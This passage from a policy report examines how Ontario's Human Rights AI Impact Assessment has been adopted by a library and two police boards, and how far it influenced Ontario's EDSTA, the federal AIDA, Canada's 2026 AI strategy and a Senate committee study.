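A few public bodies have written the Human Rights AI Impact Assessment (HRIA) into their own rules. On 27 January 2025, less than three months after the HRIA's launch, Toronto Public Library staff proposed an *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) to the library's board. The policy required the library to complete an HRIA, in addition to security and privacy assessments, before deploying an AI tool. The version published on the library's website contains the same requirement.

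The policy covers public AI tools, AI functions in existing software, and private systems that the library buys or develops. Read literally, it requires an HRIA whatever the level of risk, even for a minor feature in an office program, though the early questions would let staff finish quickly in such a case. The staff report also described plans to include the policy's requirements in new contracts and service agreements, which could make vendors aware of the HRIA.

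Two police boards followed in 2026. Ontario has no provincial framework for AI in policing, so local boards set the rules, according to Global News' *London police latest Ontario force to introduce artificial intelligence framework*. The Niagara Police Service Board's *A By-law to Establish the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (2026), passed on 28 May, adopts the joint principles and directs the chief of police to follow them. To get approval to buy and deploy a system rated moderate, high or critical risk, the chief must give the board a report that includes the findings of an HRIA. The board can then ask for more analysis before deciding.

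The Hamilton Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Policy* (2026), in effect since 23 July, has the same two requirements in almost identical words, so the two boards probably did not develop them independently. In a background note, Hamilton's board says that documented risk assessment is key to showing due diligence if someone brings a human rights complaint or a constitutional challenge.

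The two police boards' rules are the strongest examples of adoption, because a chief who ignored the HRIA would be breaking them. But the requirement depends on a risk rating that the police service assigns first, and neither board defines the levels. If the service rated a system as low risk, the chief would not have to report the HRIA findings. The HRIA's own sorting rule would treat most policing systems that affect the public as high risk. Each chief must also keep a public registry of AI systems, but it does not have to include the HRIA findings.

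The boards adopted the general statement of each joint principle, with some changes, but not the detailed measures below it, such as the option of a human decision-maker. Instead, they require human review of everything an AI system produces. They also dropped the words that place the duty to prevent discrimination on institutions, so in their version "AI systems" must prevent it. This change probably has little effect, since the Code binds the police anyway.

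### Evidence of completed assessments

Although some rules require an HRIA, brief web searches on Ontario municipalities, hospitals, school boards, police boards and the Toronto Public Library found no completed HRIA and no count of the organizations that had used the tool. The searches did not cover private employers, vendors or procurement terms, and organizations may have completed assessments without publishing them. The two police boards have had little time to publish one.

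Soon after the launch, the OHRC told The Cord, a student newspaper, that early responses from the AI sector were positive but that it was "unaware of any organizations that have used the HRIA" (*New human rights assessment tool launched*). The OECD's *Human Rights Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment*, an undated entry in its catalogue of AI tools, lists no use cases. Both are weak evidence that the tool was not being used, because the OHRC's statement came so early and organizations have to choose to submit use cases to the catalogue.

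The OHRC publishes usage figures for some of its other resources. Law Times' *Ontario Human Rights Commission 2024–25 annual report touches upon AI impact assessments* reports more than 215,000 users of the commission's online learning materials but gives no figure for the HRIA.

Ontario municipalities have heard about the tool through two associations. The province's association of municipal managers, clerks and treasurers added it to a members-only list of resources, as AMCTO's *Human Rights AI Assessment Tool* announced. On 18 August 2026, OHRC analyst Alfred Fung presented the HRIA at the annual conference of the Association of Municipalities of Ontario. His slides appear with PwC's *Governing municipal AI for privacy and human rights* (2026). Fung's examples of the HRIA's application were mainly government policies and guidance, along with a playbook for AI product developers from the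 Vector Institute, an AI research organization in Toronto, and included no completed assessments.

Fung also noted that some municipalities were using the federal Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The accounting and consulting firm PwC told the same audience that the federal directive does not bind municipalities but that its tools are "borrowable". Even among Ontario public bodies, the HRIA therefore seems to compete with an assessment that, at least in early 2025, covered discrimination much less.

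At the same session, the IPC's Javier Ruiz-Soler told municipalities that organizations were already applying the joint principles, though the slides don't name any. The police policies in Niagara and Hamilton partly support his claim, since both boards had adopted the principles by then.

Lack of staff may be one reason completed assessments are hard to find. In a survey of 220 Canadian decision-makers that PwC cited, 72% of organizations called responsible AI a top priority, but just over a third had no dedicated AI governance function. An organization without one would struggle to assemble the team of technical, legal and community experts that the HRIA calls for.

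### The warning on surveillance pricing

In autumn 2026, the OHRC applied the same ideas to retail. Surveillance pricing uses AI and personal data to set an individual price for each customer, whereas dynamic pricing responds to market demand. The OHRC warned that surveillance pricing could violate the Code if retailers charge people more because of information connected to a protected ground, according to Dino (2026) in *Ontario Human Rights Commission warns surveillance pricing could violate Human Rights Code*.

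The OHRC gave hypothetical examples in which a woman pays more than a man for a late-night ride, a person with a mobility disability pays more for food delivery, and an Asian customer pays more for decorations before Lunar New Year. It urged businesses considering using AI or personal data to consult the HRIA and the joint principles. The IPC and OHRC had written the principles for public bodies, so this referral extends their audience to private retailers, but it does not extend the principles' legal force.

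To see how the HRIA would apply, suppose a delivery company's software charges $6 to customers who never collect their own orders and $4 to everyone else. If 80% of customers with a mobility disability never collect their orders, customers in that group pay an average of $5.60 (0.8 × $6 + 0.2 × $4). If 40% of other customers never collect theirs, those customers pay an average of $4.80. The software can produce this 80-cent difference without any information about disability, because collection habits act as a proxy for it.

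The company would need to look for such a proxy to answer question 16 of the HRIA. But few delivery companies know which of their customers are disabled, so this one would probably fall into category IV (high risk, unable to assess). Customers are even less able to find the problem, since each sees only one price.

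## Influence on Ontario and federal AI policy after AIDA

Most of what Ontario and the federal government have done on AI since 2024 shares the aims of the HRIA and the joint principles but does not cite them or copy their wording or requirements. Citing or copying them would be good evidence of influence. Shared aims are much weaker evidence, because safety, transparency and accountability were common goals of AI policy before either tool existed.

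### What the OHRC and LCO asked of Bill 194

The Ontario government introduced Bill 194 on 13 May 2024. One part of it became the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act (EDSTA). Public bodies using AI would have to inform the public about their systems, set up an accountability framework and manage risks. The bill left almost all the details to later regulations. In its submission, *Bill 194 Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector* (2024), the Law Commission of Ontario counted three sections on AI in the bill, covering a page and a half.

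The Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) wrote the letter *Bill 194, Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector* to the responsible minister a few months before the HRIA came out. The OHRC welcomed the bill but objected that its preamble mentioned privacy and not human rights. One example in the letter was the Peel District School Board, west of Toronto, which had used an AI system to screen applicants for teaching jobs. Independent reviewers found that the system chose people who resembled earlier successful hires, and that it may have screened out qualified racialized candidates.

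The OHRC wanted the Act to include the principles from its 2023 statement with the IPC, in a declaration like the one in Ontario's policing statute. It also wanted risk management to include a compulsory assessment of effects on rights under the Code and the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The OHRC was less firm when it launched the HRIA, which it only called on organizations to use. In its letter, the OHRC told the minister that the HRIA was coming but did not ask the government to make that tool compulsory.

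Some of the other requests would have made the Code easier to enforce. Public bodies would have had to tell people, on request, how an AI system had used their personal information in a decision. They would also have had to keep the data long enough for people to exercise their rights; the OHRC pointed to the one-year deadline for applying to the Human Rights Tribunal.

On 14 November 2024, about a week after the HRIA's launch, the OHRC repeated its main requests to the legislative committee studying the bill. The *OHRC submission to the Standing Committee on Justice Policy on Bill 194* (2024) called for a "no-go" zone of prohibited uses and for a focus on policing and social assistance, alongside schools, hospitals and children's aid societies. The OHRC's earlier letter had explained the concern about social assistance with a case from Denmark, where the government used AI to look for welfare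 fraud. Only 8% of about 50,000 investigations led to any punishment, and people lost their benefits while they waited for the result.

The LCO sent the committee ten recommendations the next day, most of them with draft amendments. Under its proposals, a public body would have to assess an AI system's effects on privacy, human rights and procedural fairness before deploying it, list the system in a public registry, and tell people when AI had made or aided a decision about them. An AI commissioner independent of the government would review the Act within two years. The LCO wanted the province to develop its own impact assessment tool, so accepting all the amendments would not necessarily have made the HRIA compulsory.

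The Dais, a policy institute at Toronto Metropolitan University, had also asked for a human rights assessment. *Ontario Bill 194* (Tessono, Gibson and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the government assess its own regulations rather than individual AI systems. It cited the EU AI Act as the model, although the assessment in Article 27 of that Act covers the use of an AI system. The brief came out in June 2024, before the HRIA, so it supports the idea behind the tool but does not respond to it.

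### What the government enacted

Bill 194 became law on 25 November 2024, ten days after the LCO's submission.

| Subject | OHRC request | LCO request | EDSTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | In the preamble and a declaration of principles | In the preamble | Privacy is in the preamble, but human rights are not |
| Impact assessment | Compulsory, covering Code and Charter rights | Compulsory before deployment | No explicit duty to assess human rights |
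| Prohibited uses | A clear "no-go" zone | Public consultation to identify them | Regulations can prohibit uses |
| Policing | A priority area | Explicit coverage of police, courts and tribunals | Depends on regulations |
| Oversight | Clearer government powers to deal with unlawful systems | An independent AI commissioner | No independent commissioner |

EDSTA does not cite the HRIA or adopt its requirements. It shares the aims of transparency, accountability and risk management, but those were in the bill before the HRIA existed. Similar wording is weak evidence of influence, because "transparent" and "accountable" appear both in the 2023 principles and in Ontario's own draft principles for ethical AI, which the LCO discussed in its submission. The more distinctive phrase "human rights affirming" would be better evidence, but EDSTA does not contain it.

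Tessono and colleagues listed police service boards among the bodies that the bill covered, whereas the LCO wrote that the bill excluded AI used in criminal justice. Both descriptions have some basis. The bill's definition of a public sector entity included institutions under Ontario's municipal privacy law, and police boards are among these. But the AI duties would apply only to entities and circumstances named in regulations, so a police board could meet the definition and still have no duties. The LCO wanted the duties to apply to every public sector entity that used AI, without depending on regulations. It was also preparing a separate report on AI in criminal justice and attached an excerpt to its submission. The police boards in Niagara and Hamilton later adopted the joint principles and the HRIA on their own authority.

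Public bodies must still follow the Code even though EDSTA leaves out human rights. The omission mainly weakens prevention. A ministry that buys the résumé screener must not discriminate, but nothing in EDSTA itself requires the ministry to test the screener for discrimination first.

Even a duty set by regulation might be hard to enforce. Tessono and colleagues pointed out that, under the bill, failing to comply would not affect a decision's validity. If regulations required a human rights assessment and a ministry skipped it, an applicant could not have a decision overturned for that reason alone. They recommended that an independent regulator, such as the IPC, oversee the law.

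### Regulations without AI rules

In March 2026, the Ontario government made two regulations under EDSTA that took effect on 1 July. The government's web page *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act* describes one on cyber security and one on children's data. Hospitals, colleges, universities, school boards and children's aid societies must assess their cyber security every two years and report critical incidents within 72 hours. School boards must also give written notice when they share a student's personal digital information with outside software.

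As of July 2026, the page listed no regulation on AI. For example, a school board that sent students' records to an app for predicting their grades would have to notify parents, but the new regulations would not require it to check whether the predictions were worse for Black or disabled students. The OHRC's letter had described complaints about similar systems in the United States.

In April 2026, an IPC official called the result an "empty shell" and advised public bodies to use the joint principles in the meantime. The OHRC had asked the government in 2024 to put an earlier version of those principles into the Act. When the government did not, the OHRC and IPC issued the principles as guidance in January 2026, which now partly fills the gap the OHRC had wanted legislation to fill.

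The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive, which took effect in December 2024, sets AI rules for Ontario ministries and provincial agencies. On its page about the directive, the Government of Ontario describes the subject as the transparent, responsible and accountable use of AI, and suggests that other organizations use the directive's principles in their own policies. The page refers readers to the IPC for help with privacy law but does not mention the OHRC, the HRIA or the joint principles.

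The directive is more than a year older than the joint principles, so its original text could not have cited them, but it could have drawn on the 2023 statement or on advice from the OHRC. By the time of its Bill 194 letter, the OHRC had been meeting with the ministry to advise on guidance for generative AI and other parts of the province's AI framework. These meetings make some influence on provincial policy plausible, but they do not show which advice the ministry took. The OHRC's August 2026 presentation to municipalities also listed government policies and guidance among the HRIA's applications, which suggests that officials know of the tool.

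The Working for Workers Four Act's disclosure rule for AI in hiring took effect on 1 January 2026 for employers with 25 or more employees. The *Canadian Lawyer* opinion article "Using AI-powered recruitment platforms can compound your liability for discrimination" calls the rule a meaningful but insufficient step. The rule does not require employers to test for discrimination before deployment, and it gives rejected applicants no way to challenge the result. The OHRC made a submission on the bill in February 2024, before the HRIA existed, and the disclosure rule contains nothing distinctive to the HRIA.

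### AIDA and its end

The federal government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have replaced the federal privacy law for companies. AIDA would have applied mainly to companies that developed, sold or operated AI systems in interprovincial or international trade. A company responsible for a "high-impact" system would have had to:

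- identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output;
- monitor whether these measures worked, and keep records;
- publish a plain-language description of the system;
- notify the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

"Biased output" meant output that unjustifiably disadvantaged a person, directly or indirectly, on a ground protected by the Canadian Human Rights Act. A company that broke these rules could have been fined up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater.

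AIDA's definition of biased output was close to questions 15 to 22 of the HRIA, which form its core. In autumn 2023, the minister proposed classifying systems used for hiring decisions as high-impact. Under that proposal, a company selling a résumé screener would probably have had to do work similar to the HRIA.

The HRIA came out more than two years after AIDA, so it cannot explain the similarity. If anything, AIDA influenced the HRIA. Law Times reported that the LCO considered AIDA one of the signs that governments might make human rights impact assessments mandatory.

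Bill C-27 died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and prorogued Parliament. The HRIA was then two months old. In April 2026, Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, told the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights that the government had signalled no current plans to revive AIDA (*Evidence*, 2026).

Scassa also described a constitutional obstacle to putting human rights at the centre of such a law. The federal government based Bill C-27 on its power over trade and commerce. It resisted calling privacy a fundamental human right in the bill because it feared courts would see human rights language as an intrusion on provincial powers. The same fear could make Ottawa reluctant to impose a broad human rights assessment on companies. The obstacle is probably not a complete barrier, since AIDA's definition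 of biased output already relied on human rights law.

### The OHRC's advice on the federal strategy

After AIDA died, the federal government turned to a national AI strategy. The OHRC's *Informing Canada's renewed AI Strategy* (29 October 2025) made three main recommendations. The strategy should recognize Canada's human rights laws and international commitments, include the six principles, and encourage human rights impact assessments in the public and private sectors. The OHRC presented the HRIA as a tool for this purpose. Groups that audit AI systems had told the OHRC that organizations often overlook discrimination because they lack the expertise to find it.

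The OHRC used the word "encourage" here, although a year earlier it had asked Ontario to make assessments compulsory for public bodies. It may have thought encouragement was the most it could get, since a strategy is not a statute and the audience this time included companies. Even full acceptance of this recommendation would have left the HRIA voluntary.

The OHRC also relied on the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which Canada has signed and which calls for measures to identify, assess and reduce risks to human rights. However, at the April hearing, Senator Kim Pate noted that signing the convention did not make it legally binding on Canada.

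Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the federal AI strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) has six pillars, and the one on protecting Canadians calls for modern privacy and online safety laws, national capabilities in AI safety, and secure government systems. The government also aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. It presents trust as a condition for this growth, which resembles the OHRC's argument that human rights safeguards would encourage people to adopt AI.

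There is little sign that the OHRC's submission caused the resemblance. The strategy's opening chapters, on its vision, intended outcomes and pillars, mention neither the OHRC nor the HRIA. The government also received more than 11,000 submissions, many of which probably discussed trust and safety.

The OHRC praised the consultation's draft vision statement for referring to the protection of human rights. The vision chapter of the final strategy refers to "shared values" but does not use the phrase "human rights".

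The strategy also deferred much of the legislation. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) promises new legislation, investments and programs over five years. The law firm Deeth Williams Wall's summary, *AI for All*, likewise describes modernized privacy legislation and new online safety laws. On launch day, Riehl (2026) reported in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* that there were few details on the privacy rules. Privacy reform could restrict how the résumé screener uses applicants' data, but would not necessarily require anyone to compare the results for women and men.

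### Criticism from human rights and policy groups

The CHRC responded to AI for All within days. According to Canadian Lawyer, it urged the government to use the strategy to advance human rights law, not merely comply with it. Its priorities included accessibility, gender equality and substantive equality, which considers people's actual circumstances rather than just treating everyone identically. The CHRC also called for organizations to assess human rights impacts before deploying AI systems. The HRIA serves that purpose, and the CHRC had contributed to it, so this position shows continued rather than new support for the tool.

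*Canada still has no meaningful AI regulation*, published in 2026 by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a progressive research institute, made the broader criticism that no binding legal obligations governed the development and operation of AI in Canada. Taken literally, this goes too far, because human rights and privacy laws apply to AI systems and the federal directive on automated decisions binds departments. But the institute was right that Canada had no general AI statute like the one AIDA would have created. The article also noted that the government's consultation report, released in February 2026, recorded concerns about systemic bias, transparency and accountability. The government therefore knew of these concerns four months before it published the strategy.

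### The Senate's study

The Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights studied AI's effects on human rights and economic security between February and May 2026. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, warns that AI's harms may outweigh its benefits unless Canada applies "a human rights lens" to its development and deployment. The report identifies problems including algorithmic discrimination, workplace surveillance and the absence of meaningful accountability mechanisms. These conclusions are close to the OHRC's, but one would expect a human rights committee to reach them even without the Ontario tools.

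An exchange at the 20 April hearing suggests that the tools were not prominent. Senator Marilou McPhedran said that, as far as she knew, Canada had no guiding principles with a very clear focus on human rights, and asked what such principles would look like in a law. The OHRC and IPC had published their joint principles three months earlier. Scassa discussed Bill C-27, the Constitution and children's privacy in response, but did not mention the joint principles. This is only weak evidence that the tools were little known, because McPhedran was asking mainly about legislation and the joint principles are provincial guidance.

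Scassa told the committee that algorithmic discrimination is complex to investigate and prove, and that human rights commissions need enough resources to do so. She also wanted governments to consider whether human rights statutes need amending. More money for investigations would help commissions address systems that organizations have never assessed, which a voluntary questionnaire such as the OHRC's cannot do.

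In its letter on Bill 194, the OHRC also asked for explainability requirements that public bodies would have to meet before using an AI system. But David Lie, a computer engineering professor at the University of Toronto, told senators that nobody yet has methods to explain the most complex and capable models, and that the problem is getting worse. He thought it better to restrict the use of unexplainable systems so that they do not affect people's rights.

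The two positions are closer than they look. Under the OHRC's proposal, a public body could retrieve the information a person needs to do the task by hand and check the result. A ministry could check a single job application this way without understanding the model. However, redoing one decision would not reveal a pattern across hundreds of applicants, so the ministry would still need the HRIA's comparison of results.

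Lie also wanted Parliament to revisit parts of Bill C-27. Another witness, the legal scholar Martin Kwan, warned that rules like the EU's could provoke trade retaliation from the United States. Scassa agreed that AI regulation could strain trade relations but said Canadians were vulnerable without it.

By the end of 2026, MPs were considering a standing House of Commons committee on AI. The proposal had attracted interest from several parties, according to *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament’s agenda* (Legree, 2026), and MPs were already busy with many studies of how AI affects different industries and groups of people.
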